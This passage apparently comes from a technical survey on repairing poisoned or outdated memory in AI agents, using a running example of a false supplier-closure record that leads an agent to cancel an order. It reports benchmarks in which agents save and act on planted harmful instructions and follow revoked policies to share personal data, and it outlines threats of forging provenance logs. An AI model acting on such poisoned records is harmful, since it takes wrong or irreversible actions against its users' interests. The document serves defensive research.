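Wang and colleagues built 150 test cases in shopping, travel booking and customer support. In each, they planted a false value, an outdated memory, another user's memory or an inaccurate summary. They kept only cases in which the fault changed the final answer and had at least one other effect.

An answer counted as recovered if it contained all the expected facts and none of the false ones. The researchers then loaded the repaired store into a fresh agent and repeated the last question. Recurrence is the share of recovered cases in which this second answer was wrong. The table gives the results with GPT-4o.

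| Method | Answers recovered | Recurrence | Good memories kept | Model calls per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty the memory and ask again | 40.7% | 19.7% | 0% | 4.0 |
| Delete the affected memories that the agent retrieved and ask again | 34.0% | 43.1% | 78.9% | 4.1 |
| Let a model judge plan the repair | 77.3% | 12.1% | 100% | 9.8 |
| Dependency-guided repair | 85.3% | 26.6% | 100% | 5.7 |
| Dependency-guided repair, replaying every step it can | 84.0% | 7.1% | 100% | 24.0 |

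Dependency-guided repair recovered more answers than the model judge and used 41.8% fewer model calls, but more of its errors came back. Combining the two rates shows that 94 of the 150 cases were right both times with dependency-guided repair, compared with 102 with the judge. Replaying every possible step raised the number to 117 but took about four times as many calls as dependency-guided repair.

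Outdated memories account for most of the difference. They caused 25 of the 34 recurrences, and 78.1% of the recovered cases of this type failed the second time. Suppose a store contains a traveller's old preference for economy flights but not the newer one for business class. The repair deletes the old preference. If the replay doesn't also save the new one, the agent may still answer correctly from the conversation, but a fresh agent that has only the store cannot. This probably explains why wider replay helps, since it repeats more of the steps that write to memory. An operator who knows the current fact could write it to the store directly, which would take less work than wider replay.

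The judge's advantage also depends on the model.

| Model | Right both times with the judge | Right both times with dependency-guided repair |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 102 of 150 | 94 of 150 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 99 of 150 | 100 of 150 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 74 of 150 | 93 of 150 |

Each result comes from a single run, so the small differences could be due to chance. With all three models, dependency-guided repair needed fewer calls than the judge, so that advantage is more consistent.

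The researchers also adapted 50 cases from LongMemEval-V2, a benchmark of long agent histories. Dependency-guided repair recovered 68.0% of answers, and the judge recovered 26.0%. The next best method, which repairs the agent's steps but not the memory, recovered 54.0%. Recurrence after dependency-guided repair was only 5.9%, but these cases contained planted false values and no outdated memories, and planted false values never recurred in the main test.

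### When one good source is not enough

The support check in step 3 is lenient. Wang and colleagues give the example of a plan that sets both a destination and a budget. The method keeps the plan if one unaffected source supports the destination, even if the budget came from a faulty memory.

The same rule would fail on the buyer's question. The agent's claim that C12 had lapsed cites r1 and r5, and r5 is unaffected, so the method would keep the claim. The method always generates a new final answer, but it would give the agent the old claim as reliable context, and the agent could easily repeat the mistake.

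Record r4 would stay in the store for the same reason. Even without r5, it would probably stay, because the method quarantines an unsupported derived memory only if that memory contains a number, identifier, date or status term that also appears in a faulty memory and in no clean one. "Norda has closed" and "Contract C12 has lapsed" share no such term.

The experiments hardly tested the removal of derived records. In the 150 cases, 141 of the 143 suspected derived memories passed the support check, and the method quarantined none. The method therefore repaired the store mostly by deleting memories that someone had already identified as faulty and writing replacements. Removing the support check raised recovery slightly, to 88.0%, but lowered the share of good memories kept to 98.6% and increased model calls by 14%.

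### Checking a belief before acting on it

Dependency-guided repair can't reverse an action outside the store. The system in *MemTX* tries to stop unchecked beliefs from causing such actions, as well as repairing the store afterwards. An agent first saves a record as a draft, which other agents normally can't see. The record must pass four checks before the system commits it, which means accepting it for general use:

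1. **Evidence.** The writer's confidence is at least 0.6, unless the source is highly trusted.
2. **Validity.** The record applies at the present time.
3. **Conflict.** If another record gives a different value for the same thing, the system rejects a write that began before the other record was committed. Otherwise the more authoritative source wins, and a tie between different sources goes to a person. This check also stops an agent from copying private information into a record with a wider audience.
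4. **Dependencies.** None of the record's ancestors is awaiting withdrawal.

A gate then blocks irreversible tool calls, such as sending an email or paying a refund, while any drafts, including the agent's own, could still change what the agent knows. For tasks declared to have outside effects, a stricter form of the gate also requires the store to contain at least one record marked "action-safe", meaning it passed the checks as part of such a task.

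The gate would probably have delayed the cancelled order a1 but not prevented it. If the agent was confident about the web page and the store held nothing else about Norda's status, r1 would have passed all four checks, and r4 could have followed. The checks would have helped if an agent had already stored "Norda is trading" from the official register, because they would then have favored that more authoritative source over r1.

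*Cordon* (2026) describes a similar system that holds back outside actions until it has checked them together with the records and permissions behind them. *Authority at Commit Time* (2026) explains why such checks have to come before the action. Once a payment or message has gone out, later log entries can record it, compensate for it or refer it to a person, but they can't undo it. Everything that leaves the system therefore has to be checked first, including a "read-only" request that sends confidential data to an outside service.

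### Repair by type of record

If a committed belief later proves false, MemTX follows its recorded descendants and treats each according to its type.

| Type | Repair | In the Norda store |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | Revoke it permanently | r3 and r4 |
| Summary, profile, index entry or shared copy | Quarantine it until someone rebuilds it | r6 and r7 |
| Reversible action | Log that it needs compensation | a1, if the tool's label is "reversible" |
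| Irreversible action | Log it as an effect that the system cannot take back | a1, if the tool's label is "irreversible" |

MemTX correctly withdraws r4, but it also withdraws r3, which r2 still supports. Dependency-guided repair makes the opposite mistake, correctly keeping r3 but also keeping r4. In how-provenance terms, MemTX multiplies a record's parents together, so the record needs all of them, while dependency-guided repair adds them, so any one is enough.

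The researchers tested MemTX and eight other methods with five models. The main test had 60 traps and 30 ordinary tasks, so a system that blocked everything would score badly. MemTX handled 76–96% of the cases correctly and came first with four of the models. With the strongest model, GPT-5.5, it scored 75.6%, a statistical tie with the 77.8% scored by a version of Cordon that also withdrew descendants. On 56 harder cases, many combining several faults, MemTX scored 88–93% with four models, and no other method scored above 77% with any of them. With the weakest model, MemTX scored 52%, still the best result.

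In 24 simulated refund cases, MemTX was the only method that never took an irreversible action based on a wrong value. The others took such actions in 12.5–50% of cases. However, the researchers designed the tests around the kinds of fault MemTX is meant to handle, so the results don't measure how often it would prevent harm in a real company.

A program also checked the software's behaviour in 5.5 million possible states, with up to four records and three simultaneous transactions. It found no state in which the gate broke its rule or a recorded descendant of a withdrawn record remained active. Earlier checking had exposed a bug in which cancelling a transaction left some descendants in use.

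These guarantees have several gaps:

- **Missing parents.** If an agent copies private information into a shared summary without naming the source, the system has no link to check. All nine methods failed every test of this kind with every model.
- **Repeated attempts.** If the system rejects an outdated write, the agent may try again in a new transaction. The write then no longer looks late, and can succeed if its source has enough authority.
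- **Compensation.** MemTX logs that an action needs compensation, but doesn't carry it out.
- **Fixed labels.** Each tool is either reversible or irreversible, although a refund may be reversible until the bank settles it.
- **The stricter gate.** The main model tests used only the basic form. When the researchers applied the stricter form to every task, it made almost no difference with the stronger models if the store already had action-safe records. Otherwise it caused 13–17 more failures on the 56 harder cases. An action-safe record about something unrelated is also enough to satisfy it.

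### Can the cancelled order be undone?

The right repair for a1 depends on what has happened since the agent cancelled the order. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts agents' actions into five classes, and a1 could belong to any of them except the class for actions that change nothing.

| Situation | Class | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| The cancellation is still waiting in the manufacturer's own system | Restorable | Set the order back to "open" |
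| Norda has received it but will accept the order again for a small fee | Compensable | Place the order again and pay the fee |
| Norda has promised the parts to another customer | Hard to recover | Have a person negotiate |
| The parts never came, and a factory missed a deadline | Irreversible | Record the loss and deal with its consequences |

An action is restorable only if the system has a complete record of the earlier state, the person or agent responsible can restore that state without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. The cancellation is no longer restorable once Norda has read it, even if the manufacturer has a perfect backup.

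Waghmare and Sufi also classified 536 tools that agents can use. Of the 203 that change something, they labelled 115 as irreversible and only 31 as restorable. These labels are rough. When Sufi reviewed 148 of them with help from an AI, only 75 of the new ratings matched the originals.

Even when an action can be undone by restoring an old copy, doing so can erase later work. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's database tests, a reverse update that ran only if the agent's value was still there never overwrote a later change. Similarly, the manufacturer could reopen the order only if nobody has changed its status since the agent did.

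By default, Waghmare and Sufi's gate requires a person to approve any action that is compensable or worse. In 1,209 recorded runs without an attack, it would have required 1,904 approvals, or about 1.6 per run. That rate may be acceptable for cancelling orders, but approval alone might not have stopped a1, since a buyer who sees that the contract has lapsed has little reason to object. An approval request that also showed the lineage would be more useful, because the buyer could see that the cancellation rested on a single web page.

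### Sagas and compensating actions

Planning compensation in advance is an old idea from databases. Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *SAGAS*, wanted to stop long transactions from locking data that other people needed. They proposed splitting a long transaction into a saga, which is a series of shorter transactions T1, T2, …, Tn that each take effect immediately. Each step has a compensating transaction, C1, C2 and so on, except that the last step may not need one. The system then guarantees one of two sequences:

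- T1, T2, …, Tn, if everything succeeds
- T1, T2, …, Tj, Cj, …, C2, C1, if the saga has to stop after step j

A compensating transaction undoes the effect of a step without necessarily restoring the old data. For example, to cancel an airline seat reservation, the system subtracts one from the current number of reservations. It doesn't restore the old number, because other customers may have booked or cancelled in the meantime.

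Suppose the agent that cancelled the order with Norda also took two further steps.

| Step | Compensation |
|---|---|
| T1: cancel the order with Norda | C1: place the order again |
| T2: order the parts from another supplier | C2: cancel the second order |
| T3: tell the factory about a new delivery date | C3: send a correction |

If T3 was the last step, the original saga design might not include its compensation, C3, because a completed saga no longer needs to be reversed. But an agent's last action needs a compensation too, because a false belief is often discovered only after the job is finished.

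The reverse order can also be wrong for this repair. A saga would run C3, C2 and then C1, which cancels the replacement parts before anyone knows whether Norda can still deliver. If Norda refuses, the factory gets no parts. A buyer should contact Norda first and keep the replacement order until Norda confirms it can deliver.

Some recent systems for agents use the same approach. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) logs an agent's actions and, if the task cannot recover, runs the compensations in reverse order without relying on the model to work out what to undo. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) requires every instruction for an outside action to include a compensation, but acknowledges that a sent email cannot be taken back.

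Garcia-Molina and Salem suggest following a mistaken letter with a second one that explains the problem, and a mistaken cheque with a message asking the bank to stop payment. They note that firing a missile may be impossible to compensate for. If a compensation fails, they suggest trying an alternative or having a person fix the problem while the saga stays open. If Norda's ordering system rejects C1, the repair should likewise stay open and go to a buyer.

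How far the compensation should go is partly a business decision. *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions* describes a customer who returns goods after the sale has led the shop to order new stock and add the customer to its mailing list. The shop can refund the customer and still keep the stock order, the mailing-list entry or both. Similarly, the manufacturer might keep the second supplier as a backup even after Norda reinstates the order.

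### After money or messages have left

Provenance can show which payments and emails an agent sent because of a bad record, though it can't bring them back. *Always-On Agents* calls this rollback traceability. Every action keeps a link to the records that justified it, so anyone who discovers a bad record has a limited list of decisions to repair. Only 27 of the 435 works that the survey coded offered any form of rollback.

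For r1, the list might look like this:

| Effect | How the operator finds it | Whom to contact | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cancelled order, a1 | The link from r4 to a1 | Norda and the buyer responsible | Ask Norda to reinstate the order |
| Thursday's answer about C12 | The log of the agent's session | The buyer who asked | Send a corrected answer |
| The weekly digest, r6 | The audit log of who opened it | Everyone who read it | Send a correction that names the false statement |

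This list must survive the repair. According to *Safe to Resume?* (2026), rolling an agent back to an earlier state can delete the record of an outside action that has already happened, so the agent may lose track of the action or repeat it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) compares several recovery systems and finds that all still leave someone to reconcile outside effects that have already happened. The log of outside actions should therefore be separate from the data that a repair can roll back. If each action also has a unique identifier that the receiving service checks, a repair that crashes and restarts will not order the same parts twice.

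The audit log shows who opened the digest, but not who believed it or what they did next. A reader may have called another supplier or told a customer to expect a delay, and the graph would include neither action. The operator should therefore use the correction to ask each reader whether they acted on the false statement, and add any such actions to the list.

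## How well do current agent memory systems remove bad records and keep good ones?

An operator without a special repair tool can still ask the agent to clean up its own memory. Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *MemSecBench*, tested how well this works. Each of their 310 cases has three stages:

1. **Write.** During an ordinary task, the agent reads a harmful instruction and may save it.
2. **Execute.** A new task gives the agent a chance to follow the saved instruction.
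3. **Forget.** The agent gets a fresh copy of its memory as it stood after the first stage, and a request to check it for unsafe entries.

In one case, a handoff document allows the agent to send volunteers' names and roles to partner organisations without asking each person, although the real rules require fresh consent. The request in the third stage is to compare the agent's memory with the authoritative documents, delete or correct only what is unsafe, and check the result. It doesn't mention the false instruction, so the agent has to find the bad record as well as remove it.

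Agents saved the harmful instruction in 84.2% of cases, and in 50.3% of all cases they also acted on it. Chen and colleagues then checked the repairs for removal and preservation. A repair passes the removal check if nothing left in the memory gives the harmful instruction, and the preservation check if every required good memory is still there in some form.

| Result of the repair | Share of poisoned cases |
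|---|---|
| Bad instruction removed, all good memories kept | 56.1% |
| Bad instruction removed, a good memory lost | 30.2% |
| Bad instruction left, all good memories kept | 6.4% |
| Bad instruction left, a good memory lost | 7.3% |

The first two rows add up to 86.3%, the share that passed the removal check, but only 62.5% passed the preservation check. Testing only removal would have missed the most common failure, collateral deletion.

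The preservation check counts losing even one good memory out of many as a failure, so the agents may have kept far more than 62.5% of the good memories. But the test is easier than repairing the Norda store, because the clean-up starts right after the bad instruction arrives, before any later run has built on it. The removal check also looks for the meaning of the original instruction, so it could miss a conclusion such as r4.

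### How much does the memory backend matter?

These figures are averages over 24 configurations, each combining one of three models, one of two harnesses (the programs that run the agent) and one of four memory backends. The "native" backend is the harness's own set of text files. Mem0 stores memories as database rows, Mem0-Graph also links them to names and topics, and A-MEM has a model annotate and connect them. The table gives the share of poisoned cases that passed both checks.

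| Harness and backend | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | MiniMax-M3 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw, native | 46% | 70% | 88% |
| OpenClaw, Mem0 | 35% | 65% | 86% |
| OpenClaw, Mem0-Graph | 39% | 56% | 87% |
| OpenClaw, A-MEM | 88% | 89% | 93% |
| Hermes, native | 37% | 47% | 51% |
| Hermes, Mem0 | 32% | 60% | 62% |
| Hermes, Mem0-Graph | 32% | 55% | 35% |
| Hermes, A-MEM | 21% | 49% | 24% |

Replacing the native memory with A-MEM raised the success rate by 41 percentage points with OpenClaw and DeepSeek but lowered it by 16 points with Hermes. These opposite effects don't show in the averages over both harnesses and all three models, where the four backends differ by only about 10 points (51–61%). The harness makes a larger difference on average, with success rates of 70% for OpenClaw and 42% for Hermes.

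The experiment doesn't show why A-MEM did so well with one harness and so badly with the other. Each harness needs its own connecting software for each backend, and that software determines how the agent can search, change and delete memories. A company that wants to know how well its agents can repair their memory therefore has to test its own combination of harness and backend.

Resistance to attack is also a poor predictor of successful repair. With OpenClaw and DeepSeek, A-MEM reduced the share of successful attacks only from 59.0% to 56.5% but nearly doubled the share of successful repairs.

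Chen and colleagues used DeepSeek-V4-Pro to judge the repairs by comparing the memory before and after. An agent's claim to have deleted something didn't count. Two people each labelled the same sample of 500 judgments, and the model's judgments matched one person's labels in 90.6% of cases and the other's in 91.8%. The sample mixes judgments about attacks with judgments about repairs, so the model's accuracy in judging only whether good records were preserved could be quite different.

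The judge's error rate of 8–9% is too high to tell whether Mem0 or Mem0-Graph is better with OpenClaw and GPT-5.5, where their results are less than a point apart. But judging errors are very unlikely to explain A-MEM's drop from 93% to 24% between the two harnesses. DeepSeek was both the judge and one of the three models tested. There is no obvious sign that this inflated its scores, since its average repair score was the lowest of the three.

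A second benchmark, *Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (2026), covers requests to forget particular information. It has 50 long dialogues and 1,742 questions that test whether the information is gone and the rest of the memory is intact. According to Ameur and colleagues, it found that current memory systems rarely complete such a request from end to end.

### Purging everything from an untrusted source

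An operator can also delete records by a fixed rule, without involving the agent. Munirathinam (2026), in *memorywire*, used a benchmark called PurgeBench to compare seven such procedures. PurgeBench adds 30 bad entries to a memory store. The entries fall into five classes: direct, laundered, dormant, procedural and entangled. An entangled entry is a harmful instruction inside an otherwise true record from a trusted source.

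PurgeBench combines three measures, each between 0 and 1. Eradication (ER) covers the removal of bad entries, utility retention (UR) covers how useful the remaining store is, and re-emergence resistance (RR) covers how well the bad entries stay away. The score is

2 × ER × UR / (ER + UR) × RR

The part before RR is the harmonic mean of eradication and retention, which is 0 if either is 0. Leaving the store alone and emptying it therefore both score 0, whereas an ordinary average would give each 0.5. A procedure that removed half of the bad entries, kept everything useful and let nothing return would score 0.67.

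The best procedure, which deleted everything from untrusted sources, scored 0.64. It removed the direct, laundered, dormant and procedural entries, but none of the entangled ones, because their source was trusted. A set of content detectors from the security organisation OWASP scored only 0.036, because they detect signs of an attack and the bad entries read like ordinary facts.

An entangled entry in the Norda store might be "Contract C12 ends if Norda stops trading, and Norda has closed." Deleting the entry to remove the false claim that Norda has closed would also lose the true contract term. The procedures that spared good records removed no entangled entries. Munirathinam's recovery tool quarantines suspicious entries from trusted sources for a person to review. Munirathinam also suggests removing only the harmful words, but hasn't tested this.

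The result is encouraging for provenance, but it is weak evidence because Munirathinam built the memory format, the recovery tool and the benchmark, and the test covered only 30 entries. Like ranking by source, the rule would lose r2 if an agent had read the official register online.

Some memory systems can't delete records precisely. Munirathinam connected five storage systems to the memorywire format and found that one of them, Cognee, doesn't provide a usable identifier for each record, so a request to delete a single record has no effect. With Cognee, Mem0 and Letta, a request to expire old records matches every record in the store if it doesn't specify any conditions.

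### Revoked records that agents still obey

Many memory systems mark an outdated fact as invalid instead of deleting it, so that someone can later check which facts the system treated as true at a given time. This is called soft revocation, and it protects agents only if searches leave out the marked records.

Shen, Toyoda and Leung (*Revoked but Still Authoritative*, 2026) tested five agent memory systems. In each of nine scenarios, the memory store held a revoked policy that allowed something harmful, such as staff sending personal data to outside vendors, and a newer policy that forbade it. An agent asked the store an ordinary question, then chose between a safe and an unsafe action. They ran every scenario ten times with each of nine models.

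They entered the policies either by writing both records directly in the system's own format or by giving the system plain text that described the change.

| System | Records written directly | Change described in plain text |
|---|---|---|
| Graphiti | Marks the old policy but still returns it | Marks the old policy in 4 of 9 scenarios |
| Mem0 | Marks the old policy and hides it by default | Keeps both policies and marks neither |
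| LangMem and Cognee | Remove the old policy | Keep both policies and mark neither |
| Zep | Not possible | Marks the old policy in 6 of 9 scenarios but doesn't show applications the mark |

The plain-text column is closer to how agents normally use memory, and there none of the five systems reliably enforced the change.

Shen and colleagues measured the harm using Graphiti and a version of Mem0 with its protective filter switched off. Agents chose the unsafe action in 43.1% of 1,620 trials. They never chose it when Mem0's filter was on.

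| Protection | Unsafe actions |
|---|---|
| None | 43.1% |
| An instruction to ignore outdated facts | 37.2% |
| A check of the chosen action against current policy | 18.1% |
| A filter that leaves marked records out of searches | 0% |

The instruction hardly helped because the agent received only the text of the two policies, without the mark or the date, so it could not tell which one was current. The old policy also came first in the search results in every scenario, perhaps partly because the researchers had often phrased the old policies more absolutely than the new ones. Real policies might not differ in this way, so 43.1% is not an estimate of how often such errors happen in companies.

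The filter's perfect score applies to agents that only read. In another test by Shen and colleagues, agents that had chosen the unsafe action saved their decision. New agents then worked on related tasks, with the filter applied to their searches.

| How the first agent's decision entered the store | Decisions stored as current records | Later unsafe actions despite the filter |
|---|---|---|
| As an explicit record | 356 of 356 | 72–83% |
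| Through Graphiti's ordinary processing | 22 of 358 | 8–13% |

The saved decision is a derived record, like r4. The filter removes the revoked policy but keeps the decision because it is unmarked. Graphiti prevented most of the damage by chance, because its ordinary processing discarded most of the decisions. An agent that logs its decisions in the store would lose that protection. Revoking a policy therefore has to include withdrawing its descendants.

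A second agent's review doesn't solve the problem if both agents use the same store. When the first agent had chosen the unsafe action, a reviewing agent that ran its own search also chose it in 96.3% of runs. It still did so in 81.7% of runs when the first agent saved nothing. With the filter on every agent's searches, neither agent chose the unsafe action.

Shen and colleagues also built a guard that looks for contradictions in the search results and withholds the older record, which can help when the store hasn't marked any as outdated. When they described the changes in plain text, the guard stopped all unsafe actions with Mem0, but with Zep it reduced them only from 364 to 315 of 810 trials. In three of the six configurations, it also withheld 25–40% of the current records retrieved. An early version treated the order of the results as a sign of age, so with a store that gave no dates,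 it hid the new policy and kept the old one. This raised the rate of unsafe actions from 0% to 100%.

### What happens when the evidence changes?

*When Evidence Changes* compares repairing a memory with rereading the current documents for every task without a memory. The test used public, de-identified records from intensive care units. Two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, had to list each patient's medications from pharmacy documents.

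In one type of test, the system revoked a pharmacy document that turned out to belong to another patient. No method listed the drug from that document in any of 288 later answers. This mostly confirms that the software worked, because every method removed the document and everything derived from it before the model answered.

In a variation closer to the case of r3, the drug in the revoked document also appeared in a valid one, so it had to stay on the list. Every method kept the drug for 18 or 19 of the 20 test patients, who were all new to the system. Good records with independent support can therefore survive this kind of repair when a model re-reads the remaining evidence or rebuilds from it.

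Replacing a fact was harder. In another test with 13 patients, one prescription changed to double the strength.

| Method | New strength listed, Qwen | New strength listed, Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Read the current documents again | 13 of 13 | 13 of 13 |
| Rebuild the whole memory | 8 of 13 | 9 of 13 |
| Rebuild only the affected records | 9 of 13 | 8 of 13 |
| Withdraw the affected records without rebuilding | 0 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
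| Change the document but leave the derived records alone | 0 of 13 | 0 of 13 |

In the last row, the models still listed the old strength for 8 of the 13 patients. The two rebuilding methods' repairs did reach the memory. In all 18 of their misses, the new strength was in the prompt, but the model left it out of its answer. In 16 of the 18, the model had already left out the same medication before the change, so most of the misses came from a weakness it had from the start.

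Re-reading also produced errors. When a correct answer had to include the new strength and keep every other medication, re-reading succeeded for 9 and 10 patients, compared with 8 and 7 for rebuilding the affected records. These differences are too small to show that either method is better. In a follow-up study with 19 other patients, re-reading had no statistically significant advantage in any of the four main tests.

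Rebuilding only the affected records took a fifth to a tenth as many tokens as rebuilding the whole memory. But counting the tokens needed to create and use the memory, the total was 3.5–4.3 times as many as re-reading these short documents took. When irrelevant documents made the records about 10,000 tokens long, it took 2–14 uses before the memory methods required fewer total tokens than re-reading everything. Part of this saving came from extractions that were cut off before they recorded all the content. Re-reading only the pharmacy documents always took the fewest tokens.

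For a small set of documents, the simplest repair may be to keep no derived records. The manufacturer could look up Norda in the official register whenever it needed to know the supplier's status. That would be less practical for a question that depends on years of notes.

### Is a deleted record really gone?

All these tests measure what an agent can retrieve or what it does next. Chen and colleagues point out that passing their removal check doesn't show that the information is unrecoverable. Whether it can be recovered matters for a customer's medical details, but rarely for a false claim about a supplier.

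In their small trial with Mem0, Ameur and colleagues also checked whether deleted information remained in storage. The messages contained three secrets, such as a door code. The researchers searched for the secrets and deleted every match, as an ordinary user of Mem0 would. None of the remaining memories mentioned a secret, but all three secrets were still in the files. Mem0's delete command copies the old text into a history of changes, and the file behind its search index also still contained the secrets.

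Leftovers can survive in several places:

- **Free database pages.** A database often marks the space of a deleted row as free without overwriting it. In a larger test, Ameur and colleagues found all 35 deleted messages in such space.
- **Search indexes.** Many indexes link each embedding to its closest neighbours, and removing one would break the links. The software therefore often only marks it as deleted. *Ghost Vectors* (2026) shows that an attacker can turn these embeddings back into approximate text. A single step of about 31 milliseconds per record reached 98.4% of the best quality the method could achieve.
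- **Backups.** Last night's backup still contains everything that someone deletes this morning.
- **Outside sources.** *Can Agents Truly Forget?* (2026) notes that an agent can use its tools to fetch forgotten information again.

### Keeping evidence and erasing data

Some of these copies exist on purpose. A history table lets an operator undo a mistaken deletion, and a quarantined record lets an auditor see why an agent cancelled an order. In Munirathinam's format, the "forget" command therefore withdraws a record by default but keeps it for audit. An optional setting makes the command erase the record permanently, for requests under the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. Article 17 gives people a right to have their personal data erased "without undue delay", with exceptions such as data that another law requires a company to keep.

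The two duties often apply to different records. The false report r1 is about a company, so the manufacturer can normally keep it in quarantine as evidence. If an agent had stored a note about a buyer's illness, the buyer could ask for it to be erased, and keeping a quarantined copy would not satisfy that request.

When both duties apply to the same record, one compromise is to erase its text but keep its basic provenance: an identifier, the time, the run and the links to other records. An auditor can then see that the record existed and what depended on it. Keeping a hash of the text is riskier, because someone could recover a phone number, for example, by hashing every possible number until one matches.

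### Destroying keys along the lineage graph

Ameur and colleagues designed Linera to erase a record and everything derived from it without having to find every copy. It encrypts each record with its own key, and it makes the keys of derived records depend on the keys of their parents. For the lapsed contract r4, the calculation is roughly

key(r4) = H(key(r1), key(r5), F(S, r4))

Here S is a master secret, F(S, r4) is a value that only someone with S can calculate, and H is a one-way function, which is easy to calculate but practically impossible to reverse. The source records have no parents, so the key of r1 is F(S, r1).

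Nobody can calculate r4's key without r1's key. If r1's key disappears for good, r4 and anything written from it become unreadable in every encrypted copy, including those in old backups.

All the keys come from the same master secret, so the system needs a way to destroy one key without losing the others. Linera arranges the secret as a tree. With four source records, for example, a random number at the top produces two numbers, A and B. A produces the keys of records 1 and 2, and B produces the keys of records 3 and 4. To forget record 2, the system saves B and the key of record 1, then destroys A and the number at the top. It can still calculate the keys of records 3 and 4 from B, but it can no longer calculate the key of record 2. The real tree has 32 levels, so forgetting a record adds at most 32 numbers to store.

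Embeddings need similar treatment because they reveal much of the text. Linera encrypts them in groups, and each group's key depends on every record in the group. To forget a record, Linera decrypts the affected groups and rebuilds them without the forgotten material.

Ameur and colleagues tested this with the planted messages they had used to compare rules for naming parents. They deleted the messages and then played an attacker who had all the files and the current master secret. The attacker searched for each secret in four ways.

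| Traces found | Ordinary deletion | One key per record | Linera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact secret in a readable record | 14 of 35 | 14 of 35 | 0 of 35 |
| Exact secret in the raw files | 35 of 35 | 0 of 35 | 0 of 35 |
| Right sentence picked from 100 by its embedding | 26 of 35 | 8 of 35 | 0 of 35 |
| Topic mentioned in a derived record | 22 of 35 | 22 of 35 | 0 of 35 |
| Any of these | 35 of 35 | 22 of 35 | 0 of 35 |
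| Any of these, with a larger model writing the memory | 70 of 71 | 67 of 71 | 0 of 71 |

Giving each record its own key removes the leftovers in the raw files, but not what the model has copied into summaries and extracted facts. The larger model copied the exact secret in 60 of the 71 cases, so this method protected few of them. The totals are somewhat high because they also count a mention of the topic as a recovered secret.

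The comparison also favours Linera because the other methods erased only the original message. A system with one key per record should do as well if it also destroyed the keys of all the derived records, but it would first have to find those records, a step Linera avoids. Both approaches depend on the store having saved the correct parents when it wrote each record.

Linera's protection also requires that the attacker not have an old copy of the master secret, so the secret has to stay out of ordinary backups. The links between records remain readable. They show that a forgotten record existed and how many others came from it, which is useful for an audit but may be sensitive.

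Linera requires every parent's key, so it also erases good records such as r3. A model can rewrite them from what is left. Withdrawing 1% of the messages halved the larger model's question-answering score, but rewriting the affected session summaries restored it.

However, Linera can't restore a record erased because of a mistaken diagnosis. If an operator blamed the contract record r5 instead of r1 and erased r5, its backups would be unreadable too. Operators should therefore quarantine a suspected error first and destroy keys only when they have a duty to erase the data.

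## Can an attacker forge, delete or exploit the provenance?

All the repairs described so far assume that the provenance is genuine. If someone deletes the link from r1 to r4, a repair misses the lapsed contract. If someone adds a false link from r1 to r2, a repair withdraws the correct register entry. An operator faces four threats, and each needs its own defence.

| Threat | Example in the Norda store | Main defence |
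|---|---|---|
| Changing or deleting past entries | Someone edits the log so that run 17 appears to have read the official register | Hash chains or Merkle trees, with checks from outside |
| Leaving entries out | A tool fetches the false page without logging it | Sending every read and write through software that logs it |
| Writing under a false identity | A rival's program stores a record in the purchasing agent's name | Digital signatures |
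| Getting an honest agent to restate bad content | The purchasing agent reads the false page and writes r1 itself | Tracking where the content came from |

The last threat is the hardest to stop, because the log is accurate. The agent really did write r1, and its signature is genuine.

### Protecting entries from before a break-in

In a hash chain, the software hashes each new log entry together with the previous hash, so changing an old entry changes all the later hashes. But an intruder who controls the machine can recompute the chain from the changed entry onwards.

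Schneier and Kelsey (1999), in *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics*, prevent this with a key that changes after every entry. The logging machine and a trusted machine elsewhere share a secret starting key, A0. For entry j, the logging machine does the following:

1. It calculates the chain value Yj = H(Yj−1, entry j), where H is a one-way function.
2. It uses the current key, Aj, to calculate a tag for Yj. Nobody can produce the right tag without the key.
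3. It calculates the next key, Aj+1 = H(Aj), and erases Aj.

Suppose an intruder takes over the logging machine just after entry 500. That machine holds only A501, and the intruder can't run H backwards to get the earlier keys. The trusted machine still has A0, so it can calculate every key and check every tag. If the intruder rewrites entry 300, the check fails. The scheme also encrypts each entry with a key calculated from Aj, so the intruder can't read the old entries.

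Schneier and Kelsey describe the scheme's limits in the conference version, *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*. After a break-in, the intruder can make the machine log anything and can delete old entries. The trusted machine detects a deletion only when it next receives the log. Cutting off the end of the log doesn't hide the deletion, because a complete log ends with a closing entry that can't be written without the right key.

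The scheme is for machines that are often offline. Schneier and Kelsey point out that a machine with a constant, reliable connection can send each log entry to the trusted machine immediately. Most company agents have such a connection, so copying their logs to a separate system under different administrators is probably simpler.

### Checking a long log with short proofs

Schneier and Kelsey assume the logging machine can be trusted until someone breaks into it. Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, assume that whoever runs the log may cheat from the start. That assumption better fits a company that stores its knowledge base with an outside provider. After each new entry, the provider has to sign a short summary of the entire log. Auditors collect these summaries and ask for proofs that they are consistent with each other.

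The summary is the top hash of a Merkle tree, which combines hashes in pairs. With eight entries, the tree has four levels:

| Level | Hashes |
|---|---|
| Entries | h1, h2, h3, h4, h5, h6, h7, h8 |
| Pairs | h12 = H(h1, h2), and likewise h34, h56 and h78 |
| Halves | h1234 = H(h12, h34) and h5678 = H(h56, h78) |
| Top | root = H(h1234, h5678) |

An inclusion proof shows that a particular entry is in the log. Suppose entry 3 is "Run 17 wrote r1 from this web page". An auditor who has the entry and the signed root needs only three more hashes from the provider: h4, h12 and h5678. The auditor then calculates:

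1. h3 from the entry itself
2. h34 = H(h3, h4)
3. h1234 = H(h12, h34)
4. root = H(h1234, h5678)

If the result matches the signed root, the log contains the entry exactly as the auditor has it, because changing even one letter of the entry would give a different root.

A consistency proof shows that the provider has only added to the log since an earlier summary. Suppose the auditor kept the root from when the log had three entries. That root was H(H(h12, H(h3, ∅)), ∅), where ∅ marks an empty place. The provider now sends h12, h3, h4 and h5678. The auditor calculates the old root from h12 and h3, and the new root from all four hashes. If both results match the actual roots, they prove that the first three entries have not changed, because h12 and h3 go into both calculations.

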